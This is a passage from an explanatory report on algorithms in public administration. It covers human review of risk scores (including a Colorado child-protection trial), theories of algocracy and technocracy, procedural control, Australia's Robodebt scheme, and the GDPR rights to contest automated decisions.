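Even the careful team leaves 1,960 honest people under suspicion, eight times as many as the 245 who remained when the agency telephoned claimants first. Agency staff who call a claimant can ask about the missing payslip, but a reviewer who reads the same records as the model may have no new information.

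### A trial in child protection

The best evidence for combining people with an algorithm comes from a government agency in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a 17-month randomised trial covering 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate and chose about 30% of reports.

A predictive model gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. Teams could see the scores for randomly selected households. They did not have to look, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

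Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills did not detect a change in repeat reports or in the number of children placed in foster care.

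The workers did not follow the scores mechanically. They investigated no more families than before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. But they made better choices about which children to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they were sent to see, compared with 6% without the scores.

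Grimon and Mills think this happened because the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them freer to consider the current allegation. In their meeting notes, teams with the score wrote more often about siblings and custody, and about whether the family's situation had changed. The benefits were almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills's explanation is less certain than the effect itself because the notes vary in quality.

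The score may also have corrected a bias. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

The trial compared workers who had a score with workers who did not. It had no group of families for whom the algorithm alone decided, because that was legally and practically impossible, so the claim that workers with the score beat the algorithm by itself rests on simulations. A further limit is that the study belongs to a research programme co-led by the tool's main developer, although the researchers registered the experiment in advance and measured harm with hospital records the developers did not have.

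Grimon and Mills's trial does not refute Green's argument. He doubts that people can act as quality control for an algorithm, but the Colorado workers used the score as one fact among many in a decision they still made themselves. The trial is also the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to have before they combine people and algorithms.

### What may account for the difference

The trial varied access to the score but not how the teams worked, so the reason it succeeded where the bail trial did not is uncertain. The bail trial may have had too few judges to show much. Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of it evaluated only one judge. Still, comparing the studies gives some idea of what a reviewer needs.

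Having information the model lacks is probably the most important factor in whether a reviewer keeps control. The Colorado model used data about a family's past but not the allegation the team was considering. The team heard that allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. In training, workers discussed a child with no recorded history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law required them to investigate whatever the score. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment saw the same facts about applicants that the generic model used, so they had little besides their own opinions to correct it with.

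The order in which people receive information may matter too. Green cites research showing that people work better with an algorithm if they must make a preliminary decision before they see its suggestion. The benefit agency could ask caseworkers to read the file and record their view before telling them why the system flagged it.

Explaining an algorithm's output helps reviewers less than one might expect. Green reports several experiments in which explanations did not help people use the algorithm, and sometimes made them trust incorrect advice more. The Colorado workers received no explanation of individual scores, but they knew what the model predicted and what information it used. At the end of the trial, supervisors still remembered that the score only summarised history. Knowing what a system leaves out may help a reviewer more than knowing why it produced a particular score.

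Reviewers also need time to find and weigh this information. About three-quarters of the Colorado discussions took less than 15 minutes, but a 15-minute discussion among five people uses an hour and a quarter of staff time. At the benefit agency, spending five minutes on each of 6,500 flags would take about 540 hours and probably leave reviewers no time to telephone anyone. Spending half an hour on each would take 3,250 hours, or roughly two officials' working time for a year.

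Reviewers need the authority to disagree with the system, but authority alone is not enough. Australian aged-care delegates cannot change a funding level even when they know the case well. Bail judges have the authority to disagree, yet the score did not improve their decisions. The EDPS adds that reviewers may have authority on paper but be afraid to use it, in case the system turns out to be right. If a caseworker clears a fraudster, she has visibly overruled a correct warning, but if she suspends an honest claimant, she can say she followed the system. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override, which could make this fear worse. Requiring reasons for agreement as well would at least make the two choices take equal work.

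Finally, reviewers need feedback. In interviews after the European Commission's experiment, professionals complained that they could not find out whether their decisions or the AI's were correct, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Some laboratory evidence supports this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in a study where they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in studies where they did not.

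Officials rarely get feedback so quickly, and the Colorado teams did not see the hospital records that showed their success. Feedback can also be one-sided. The benefit agency will learn that a suspended claimant was honest when she proves it, but it may never learn that a claimant it cleared was committing fraud. It could investigate a random sample of cleared claims, but this would trouble some honest people whom a reviewer had already cleared.

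### When software decides what the reviewer sees

A reviewer who can reject a score still cannot reject an omission she does not know about. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Its analysts type search terms into a commercial platform, which returns a list of jobseekers, and then pick a shortlist for the employer. The agency does not know how the platform ranks people and has no record of those it leaves out. Analysts follow no formal protocol and do not record their reasons, and the agency does not systematically track what happens after it sends the shortlist.

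Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did about equally well overall, but in jobs with mid-range salaries the agency shortlisted women at 79% of the rate for men. The records do not include candidates' qualifications or experience, so the gap may have several causes. With so little documentation, the agency could not tell whether its analysts were correcting the platform's biases or adding their own.

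Language models create a similar difficulty. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) explores how they could help caseworkers at a large child-welfare agency. The researchers used service plans and case notes to track whether the agency was meeting its goals for families. This approach could save caseworkers a great deal of reading, but they would need to do some of that reading to find what the model had missed.

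The experiments with judges, hiring professionals and social workers tested scores, grades and recommendations, so they are a weak guide to how well officials would check generated text. Unlike a fraud flag, a fluent summary doesn't alert the caseworker to something that needs checking. Software could link each sentence of a summary to the note it came from, which would expose invented facts but not missing ones. Someone must compare the summary with the full record to find omissions, at least for a sample of cases. The council could also send the draft minutes of a meeting about a child to the child's mother, who would notice at once if her objection were missing.

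### Who takes the blame?

Green's charge that oversight legitimises flawed systems is about how agencies and courts defend them. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the way officers had investigated. The police chief agreed, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches to use it safely. The investigators made a serious mistake, but police leaders had chosen a system that made such mistakes likely.

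Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers should receive. The service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when the public became concerned, it described the result as a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. Green finds a similar contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. Wisconsin's supreme court hoped that risk scores would improve sentencing, which they can do only if they change some sentences, but it accepted their use in Loomis's case partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without them.

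These examples show that human oversight can serve as an excuse, but not how often it leads a government to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. Amsterdam had planned human checks for Smart Check but still abandoned the model when the pilot went badly. The city had measured the model's mistakes and did not assume that its staff would catch them.

To make that attitude routine, the EDPS suggests that agencies whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is acting on its own and build their safeguards accordingly. The benefit agency would then have to justify its fraud model as if all 4,900 mistaken flags would take effect. It could use the lower figure of 1,960 only after testing how many honest people its reviewers clear.

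## Do efficiency gains cost citizens control over outcomes?

Agencies usually buy AI systems partly to save staff time, but checking the output takes staff time. A system might save time overall and also improve decisions, so that payments arrive sooner, fewer fraudsters succeed and fewer honest people are suspected. Some philosophers think citizens could still lose something important, because they would no longer understand or influence how the state treats them. Others reply that citizens have so little influence over officials now that they would lose almost nothing.

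### Good results that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. A government can fit this definition even if officials still sign every letter. His concern is opacity, which he separates from the more familiar complaint that governments collect data in secret. A claimant could agree to every use of her data and still not know why it led to a refusal.

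Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If only good results make a decision legitimate, and some people are better at getting them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund objects that the state owes people reasons they can understand. Danaher applies the same requirement to software. He argues that a procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

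He thinks results matter too. Someone who cared only about procedure could defend a respectful process that led to disaster, just as someone who cared only about results could defend treating a witness cruelly if it made the verdict more accurate.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts goods wherever there is space, so that very different products share a shelf. The workers understand why the company does this, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route for them. Danaher expects government to reach a similar state gradually, through sensible improvements. He thinks a taxpayer must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it does so, though she need not understand every line of code. Trade secrets often prevent this, as do machine learning, which can produce rules that even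 programmers struggle to interpret, and the habit of building new algorithms on top of older ones.

Danaher concedes that tax offices are short of staff and that an algorithm can find connections between financial records that people would miss. He also takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automation could protect minorities from biased officials, and that the majority may dislike it for that reason. He therefore doubts that we should dismantle these systems. But he also doubts that human review would make them legitimate, because most citizens and judges would need experts to explain the algorithm, which would give power to the experts.

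He considers giving each citizen an AI assistant to interpret the government's algorithms, but finds the example of chess discouraging. When people teamed up with computers, the best human players did not make the best teams because they second-guessed the machine too often. Such assistants now exist and can explain a published benefit rule to a claimant in plain words, but they cannot tell her how a predictive model weighed her record if the agency keeps the model secret.

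*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. This is right about the software, but the agency that chose it still has duties, and it breaches one of them if it cannot tell a claimant why it stopped her payments.

### The magical decision box

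The opposing case comes from Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*. He calls his own defence shallow because it leaves several objections unexamined, and he does not claim that the harms are trivial. It has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find those values.
2. It should carry out the policies that serve them best.
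3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain areas, such as engineering and complex economic questions.

The third premise is a supposition, and Sætra did not believe that the AI of 2020 could govern in this way. He sets these technical doubts aside by imagining that a society discovers a magical box. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it easily outperforms human experts, and Sætra thinks the society should use it even though nobody can work out how it reasons.

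Sætra answers many objections by pointing out that the harm already exists. Few people take part in politics today, so he argues that moving from rule by bureaucrats to rule by AI would change less than it seems. Politicians, he adds, already rely on economists' calculations they don't understand, and judge them by what a new tax achieves. He also suggests that more people might take part in politics if it dealt only with basic values, which are easier to debate than tax schedules. Danaher had already argued that the opacity of experts doesn't justify accepting more of it. Sætra replies that AI only needs to improve on what we have. He would count it as progress if government became more efficient and the rest of political life stayed the same.

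Sætra's conditions are that people set society's goals democratically, a human body supervises the system, and the government can scale it back. According to the University of Oslo's summary of a later talk, he argued that if human involvement in politics matters to us, we may need new and stronger defences of it.

His argument is weakest where it separates values from technique. Almost everyone would accept the goal of catching fraud without harassing honest claimants, but that goal does not settle how many honest people an agency may investigate for each fraudster, or whether error rates must be the same for travelling families as for everyone else. Amsterdam's engineers and officials had to make such choices while building a model. A council that left them all to the box would have given up much of its power over policy. The tests also prove less than they seem to, because a society can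 test the box only for results it has thought to measure.

### A voice and a veto

"Control over outcomes" can mean process control or decision control, a distinction the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker drew in the 1970s. Process control is a person's ability to present their evidence and case before a decision, and decision control is the power to determine or veto the outcome. In an ordinary lawsuit, the two sides have process control and the judge has decision control. In mediation, the two sides have both, because no outcome binds them unless they agree to it.

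Thibaut and Walker thought the best division of control depended on the dispute. In their view, a neutral expert can both gather the evidence and decide when people disagree only about a fact. If they disagree about who should get what, they should present the case themselves and let someone else decide it. A benefit claim often raises both sorts of question, such as how much a claimant earned and whether her illness makes it unreasonable to expect her to earn more. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2020) revises their theory to take more account of people's relationship with the institution that decides.

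Psychologists have tested whether having a voice in a procedure matters to people who can't veto the outcome. In one experiment, 119 undergraduates who believed they were in conflict with other participants judged a procedure fairer when it gave the two sides more process control, whether or not the final decision was binding. Decision control may still matter. Heuer and Penrod (1987), in *Effect of Third-Party Behavior on Disputant Satisfaction*, set out to explain why correlational studies in industry and law had found that people prefer mediation to arbitration, where an outsider imposes the result.

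In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues argue that a democracy cannot identify acceptable procedures without considering how the people involved perceive them. But perceptions are not enough, because people may be content with a sympathetic hearing even if it never changes a decision and so gives them no control.

A benefits claimant has never had decision control, because no state can let each person set her own payment. An official who refuses her claim overrules her as completely as a program does. But she can lose process control to automation, for example when a form has no space for the fact that matters most. Citizens as a body do have decision control, through elections and legislation. Sætra's conditions protect some of this collective power, but he says much less about the claimant. The magical box in his thought experiment accepts input, but nothing ensures that it will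 receive hers.

In *Did That AI Just Charge Me a Fine?*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2023) report a German experiment on process control. Participants used a self-service AI kiosk that appeared to have discretion to impose or waive a fine, though a researcher secretly operated it (the "Wizard of Oz" method). They did not generally object to a machine making the decision, but they viewed it more favourably when the kiosk first held a dialogue with them.

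### Why delegation can feel like a loss

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured whether people feel a loss of control when government uses AI. They begin with principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it, and the principal cannot fully watch the agent's work. For example, a homeowner can see that her new roof keeps out the rain but not whether the roofer used cheap nails. In government, voters delegate to politicians, who delegate to officials, who may now delegate to software.

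The theory normally assumes that agents may shirk because they have interests of their own. Software has none, but its results can still diverge from what the principal wanted if its training records are biased or someone defined its goal badly. More competence can make this harder to correct, since a principal struggles to check or replace an agent that greatly outperforms her. Wuttke and colleagues identify three problems:

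- Assessability concerns whether anyone can understand and check how the system decides.
- Dependency concerns whether the government could take the task back after the staff who knew how to do it have left.
- Contestability concerns whether people can challenge a decision and get it corrected.

One concern is a "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains make AI popular, so governments use it more widely, and the public notices the loss of control only when it has become hard to reverse.

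To test this, they recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through the survey company Prolific, matching the population by age, sex and political affiliation. They dropped three who failed both attention checks. The remaining 1,198 each read one short text about tax returns, one about welfare claims and one about bail, in random order. For each topic, they randomly assigned participants to a text describing officials doing the work, AI doing it with only benefits, or AI doing it with the same benefits plus one of the three problems. Participants then rated their agreement from 1 to 7 with two statements about trust in government and two about loss of control, including "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

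| What the text described | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with its benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, with benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable description of AI increased trust by half a point but also increased the feeling of lost control by about a third of a point. Adding any of the problems reduced trust below its level with officials in charge and increased the feeling of lost control by more than a point. With officials in charge, 45% of responses were on the "losing control" side of the scale, compared with 82% when people read about dependency. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about one of the problems wanted the state to use less AI.

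The large effects are less surprising given that the texts describe failures that have already happened, not just risks. In the tax version of the dependency text, the authority has laid off its auditors, systematic errors have appeared and nobody left can find the cause. The contestability version describes officials as rubber stamps in a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Readers who felt that people were losing control had therefore understood the texts correctly. The experiment shows that people care about these failures when told of them, but it did not test how they would respond to an agency that had kept its auditors and offered a quick appeal.

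The smaller effect of the favourable text is more interesting, but its cause is unclear. The text about officials focuses on delays, tedium and mistakes, while the text about AI focuses on speed and savings. Because the texts differ in efficiency as well as in who does the work, the experiment cannot separate a dislike of AI from a reaction to the other changes. A text about a well-staffed office that answered claims within a day would have helped to separate them.

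Wuttke and colleagues describe the loss of control as robust across tax, welfare and bail, but their separate results for welfare are weaker. The favourable text about welfare raised people's sense of lost control by only 0.23 points, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and raised trust by 0.67 points, more than the tax or bail texts did. The welfare text promised to cut a wait of four to six weeks to a few days, and people may mind automation less when a delay could leave someone without money for food.

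These results all describe respondents' feelings about hypothetical governments. The statements about control concern the country's decisions and "anonymous forces", so they are closer to citizens' collective decision control than to a claimant's chance to state her case. A respondent could feel powerless after reading about an AI tax office that heard objections exactly as the old one did, or feel reassured by one that had stopped hearing them without saying so.

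### Smaller and more mixed effects

Other studies found smaller or less consistent reactions. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) again tested a self-service kiosk, this time with 43 participants. Each participant completed a low-stakes task, renewing an identity card, and a high-stakes one, applying for social housing. Depending on the group, an AI decided alone, an AI decided under human supervision, or a human decided with AI advice. The researchers found no significant effect of the stakes or of who decided on measured perceptions of the system.

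With about 14 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference, so this result does not establish that people are indifferent. In interviews, the same participants mostly asked for process control. They said they valued human involvement as long as it was more than symbolic, and they wanted a conversation before the decision, so that the decision would reflect their circumstances, and another afterwards to help them appeal.

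*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports a Finnish experiment on how 3,245 citizens and 842 senior public administrators view automated decisions in child protection. Both groups considered the decisions more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a human had discretion, but the effects were larger among administrators. Officials who design safeguards to suit their own instincts may therefore overestimate how much those safeguards will reassure the public. Administrators also have a professional interest in keeping discretion.

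Attitudes vary between countries in ways that have little to do with the software. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a survey in which Germans trusted automated public decisions most, followed by Estonians and then Swedes, who also saw the greatest risk. The review also found that people's trust in AI depends on their trust in the institution using it. Answers may also depend on how concrete the questions are. In *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2025) gave a representative sample of 1,500 Estonians three specific scenarios to make the subject easier to grasp. The British participants' average trust in government was below the middle of the scale even when officials did all the work, so some apparent fear of AI may be distrust of whoever would be in charge of it.

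### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used fixed rules and no machine learning, is an example of a real loss of control. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover benefits overpaid since the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging. People on benefits had reported their income every fortnight, but the government also had figures from employers, which often covered a whole year. The software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered. If the average was high enough to reduce a person's benefit, the scheme treated the difference as a debt.

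Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000. She has no work for the other 13 fortnights of the year, claims a benefit and honestly reports zero income. Averaging divides the A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

The software turns the false income into a false debt when it applies the benefit rules. In a simplified version with invented rates, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. She was entitled to the full A$600 in each fortnight without work. An imaginary income of A$1,000 cuts that entitlement by A$425 (half of A$850), to A$175. The scheme would therefore claim A$425 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

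Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* gives the example of students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. The article summarises a report for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. The report found averaging completely inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s.

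Australia's Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later government referred to more than 500,000 victims in a statement on the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* page.

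Recipients formally had process control because they could answer the department's letter and correct the figures, but doing so might mean finding payslips from years earlier. Some people could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Tribunals rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, but the government kept using it.

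Collective control worked, but slowly. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based on averaging. The royal commission began in August 2022, after Labor had promised one in its election campaign. Its recommendations, listed in a briefing by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, include that the benefits agency should design its processes mainly around recipients.

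Robodebt is a difficult case for both Danaher and Sætra. Its central calculation was easy to understand, so Danaher's remedy of making algorithms comprehensible would not have been enough. People saw what was wrong within about a year but could not make the government stop. Sætra would judge a system by its results, but a government that counted only the debts it had raised could have considered Robodebt a success until the courts intervened.

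### What a shorter review saves

Robodebt also shows how an agency can save time by passing its work on to the public. The hypothetical benefit agency could do the same on a smaller scale. Cutting the review of its 6,500 fraud flags from 30 minutes each to three would save 2,925 of the 3,250 hours the reviews take each year, or less than two minutes for each of the 100,000 claims.

Suppose the half-hour review clears 60% of the 4,900 honest people who were flagged, and the three-minute review clears 20%. The quicker review would leave another 1,960 honest people without their payments. It would save about an hour and a half of review time for each additional person suspended. A claimant who spends a morning on hold to a government office and then looks for old payslips loses more time than that. The agency would record a saving, but officials and claimants together would have spent more time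 than before, and the claimants would also have missed their rent.

A ten-minute telephone call to each flagged person would take about 1,083 hours. Earlier calculations assumed that calls would clear 95% of honest people.

| What officials do with each flag | Staff hours | Honest people still suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it without review | 0 | 4,900 |
| Check the file for 3 minutes | 325 | 3,920 |
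| Telephone for 10 minutes | 1,083 | 245 |
| Study the file for 30 minutes | 3,250 | 1,960 |

The hours are arithmetic, but the clearance rates are guesses, and an agency would have to measure its own. Calls may work less well in practice than they do here, since people miss them and fraudsters can lie. Even if calls cleared only 70% of honest people, 1,470 of them would remain suspended, which is fewer than after the long review, and the calls would take a third of the staff time. In this example, process control is efficient, and the agency loses that benefit if it treats a hearing only as overhead.

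Software can save time without shifting the burden onto claimants. If it collected the relevant payslips and put them next to the flagged income, an official might do a 30-minute review in 15 minutes. Whether claimants benefit depends on how the agency uses the time saved.

Some efficient systems allocate a scarce service without increasing its supply, such as those that rank homeless people by risk to decide who is housed first. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show mathematically that strict ranking can widen the relative gap between groups as resources shrink. Suppose 1,000 people need housing, 500 from group X and 500 from group Y. The algorithm places 200 people in the top category, 150 from X and 50 from Y. The agency houses these 200 first, then chooses at random among the other 800.

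With 600 homes, everyone in the top category gets one and so do half of the rest, which houses 65% of group X and 55% of group Y. If the number is cut to 200, those figures fall to 30% and 10%. Members of X go from being slightly more likely than members of Y to get a home to being three times as likely, although the algorithm hasn't changed. The ranking may be justified if X's needs really are greater. But Moon and Guha warn against assuming that efficiency means "doing more with less". The most important decision for everyone on the list was how many homes to fund, and voters may pay less attention to it if officials present the shortage as a problem of allocation.

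### When speed gives people more control

Prompt payment can do more for a claimant's autonomy than a sympathetic official with a backlog, and even a prompt refusal is useful. A woman who loses her job three weeks before her rent is due can plan around a refusal that comes tomorrow, perhaps by asking her sister for a loan or giving notice on her flat. If the answer takes six weeks, she will have lost some of those options. A quick decision therefore helps her even if she had no part in choosing the software.

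*Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Henriksen, 2022) examines how robotic process automation, software that carries out routine clerical steps, has changed civil servants' daily practice and use of discretion in Swedish social services. Applicants with simple cases can benefit if such software shortens their wait. Those with complicated cases benefit if officials spend the time saved on them, which officials cannot do if the agency cuts their posts instead.

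Efficiency and participation can also rise together. Sætra cites WeBuildAI, a project in which the people affected helped design the algorithm that assigned deliveries of donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought the results were fairer. The project was far smaller than a national benefits system, and its participants were sharing out donations rather than judging one another's honesty. But they helped make decisions that Sætra's magical box would make alone, such as how to weigh fairness against efficiency.

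Automatic payments can help people carry out their own plans. Australia's Centrepay service, which began in 1998 and has more than 600,000 users, lets people on benefits have rent, electricity and other bills deducted before they receive the rest of the money. Someone who worries about spending the rent can commit herself in advance, much as a salaried worker does with a direct debit. However, critics say the scheme has put vulnerable people at risk of financial stress, particularly Indigenous Australians in remote communities. A deduction may leave someone without grocery money in a week when she would rather have paid the bill late.

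## Can a person challenge an AI-supported decision and win?

Even a fast and careful agency will sometimes stop the wrong person's payments. Contestability means that a person can, in practice, challenge such a decision and get it changed. A legal right of appeal does not guarantee this, since a claimant can have the right and still lose a case she should win. A successful challenge requires notice that the agency used an AI system, reasons specific to the case, access to the data, a reviewer with the power to change the result, and a timely remedy.

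### What a claimant needs in order to win

Suppose the hypothetical fraud model flags a cleaner whose employer changed its name in March. The payroll records list the company under both names, so she appears to have hidden a second job, and a caseworker suspends her payments. If the letter mentions only "a review of your circumstances", she will probably assume that an official read her file and disliked something in it. Telling her that a model flagged her would at least give her something to ask about. People are even less likely to suspect that a language model was involved. The mother whose objection is missing from a council's minutes, for example, may not know that software wrote them.

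The cleaner also needs reasons specific to her case. A letter saying that the model compared income, address and past claims would not help her, because it did that for all 6,500 people it flagged. If the agency told her it thinks she had two employers, she could answer at once. Computer scientists often recommend a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person what change in her record would have led to a different decision. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, point out that research on such explanations assumes the decision was correct and expects the person to apply again with better facts. The cleaner had only one employer, so she needs to correct the record rather than change her circumstances.

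She can show where the mistake came from if she has access to the payroll data. What else she needs depends on the system. If it applies fixed rules, she also needs the rules so that she can recalculate the result. If it uses a predictive model, she needs to know roughly how much each fact counted, which Eric Loomis could not find out about his COMPAS scores. If a language model summarised her file, she needs the file itself to check whether the summary left anything out.

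Her reviewer must have the power to change the result, a power that delegates in Australia's aged-care programme lack. The reviewer must also consider evidence other than the payroll records, because those would only show two employers again.

Finally, she needs an answer before she loses her flat. The agency could keep paying her until the review is over, though it would then also pay some fraudsters money it may never recover. Long queues make the problem worse. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Chatbots that help claimants write appeals may therefore lengthen the wait for everyone.

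### Designing systems that people can challenge

Some researchers want developers to plan for disagreement from the start, an approach they call contestability by design. Kars Alfrink and colleagues propose measures including safeguards built into the software and tools for overriding, examining and appealing its decisions (discussed in Karusala et al.).

At the benefit agency, a second, independent program could check every suspension and send the case to an official whenever the two programs disagreed. The agency could log the data, rules and model version behind each decision, so that a reviewer could reconstruct it months later. It could let charities appeal on behalf of a group of claimants. It could also publish past appeals with the names removed, so that the cleaner could find out that other people had the same problem. If the agency counts successful appeals by cause and finds 40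 about renamed companies, it has learned that its payroll matching is faulty.

These ideas are sensible, but most come from theory and few have been properly tested in a public agency. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues observe that researchers know little about how to build contestability around the needs of the people subject to decisions. They studied those needs using the example of a system that detects illegal holiday rentals.

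Policy discussions have mostly focused on individual review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses public responses to a discussion paper on AI. Respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but they saw it as a way to protect individuals. Most wanted the same procedures as for human decisions, especially review by a person. But individual review does not help people who never appeal, even though a fault in the payroll matching affects every claimant whose employer changes its name.

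### People who cannot use a formal appeal

Karusala and colleagues studied what happens when poor people try to contest official decisions. They spoke to 29 people near Chennai in India and 15 in the Boston area in the United States, including applicants, officials, lawyers and charity workers. The Indian applicants belonged to the Irula, a historically marginalised tribal community, and were seeking the land deeds they needed to build houses. The American applicants wanted public housing or help with rent. Neither place used algorithms for these decisions, but governments are developing such tools for housing, and the obstacles to contesting a refusal would remain if a computer made it.

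Irula applicants lost income when they travelled to a distant government office, and officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application. Women in one village said they could not "speak well or courageously" to officials as educated people could. In Boston, applicants generally had 10 days to answer a letter from the housing authority, even if they were homeless or could not read English. One woman, an immigrant from El Salvador, did not want to appeal because she thought it would stir up trouble.

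She appealed with the help of a case manager and won. When the researchers asked why the authority had refused her, she answered, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case complicates the demand for clear explanations, because she needed to understand the refusal less than she needed someone who understood it and would stay with her until the matter was settled. Karusala and colleagues call this support accompaniment, a term from the physician Paul Farmer, who used it for medical care that includes practical help and solidarity with the patient.

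Helpers also noticed mistakes that applicants would have missed. In one case, housing staff asked for information that state regulations did not require and that an undocumented immigrant might have been unable to provide. In India, charity workers went to meetings with applicants and organised joint letters from several families. This was safer than complaining alone, but not entirely safe. Residents of one village said a local leader had given them low priority for housing because they had not supported him in an election.

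The study is small, and it probably underrepresents people who had no help, because charities and lawyers helped to recruit many of the applicants. A better explanation on a website may change very little for them. An agency that saves money by automating decisions could spend some of it on independent advisers and give people much longer than 10 days to reply.

### Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right covers systems that use fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them.

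Under the contract and consent exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency will normally rely instead on a national law that authorises its decisions. Article 22 requires only that this law contain "suitable measures" to protect people, so a claimant's right to a human reviewer may depend on how the law is written.

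The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it harder for a government agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the applicant might be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

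The ruling concerned private credit, but its reasoning seems to apply to a caseworker who suspends almost everyone the fraud model flags. It would probably not apply to officials who treated a score as one fact among many, as the Colorado child-protection teams did. A claimant would therefore need evidence of how officials actually use the score, which she is unlikely to have.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's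 interest against the customer's. Loomis had no comparable right in Wisconsin.

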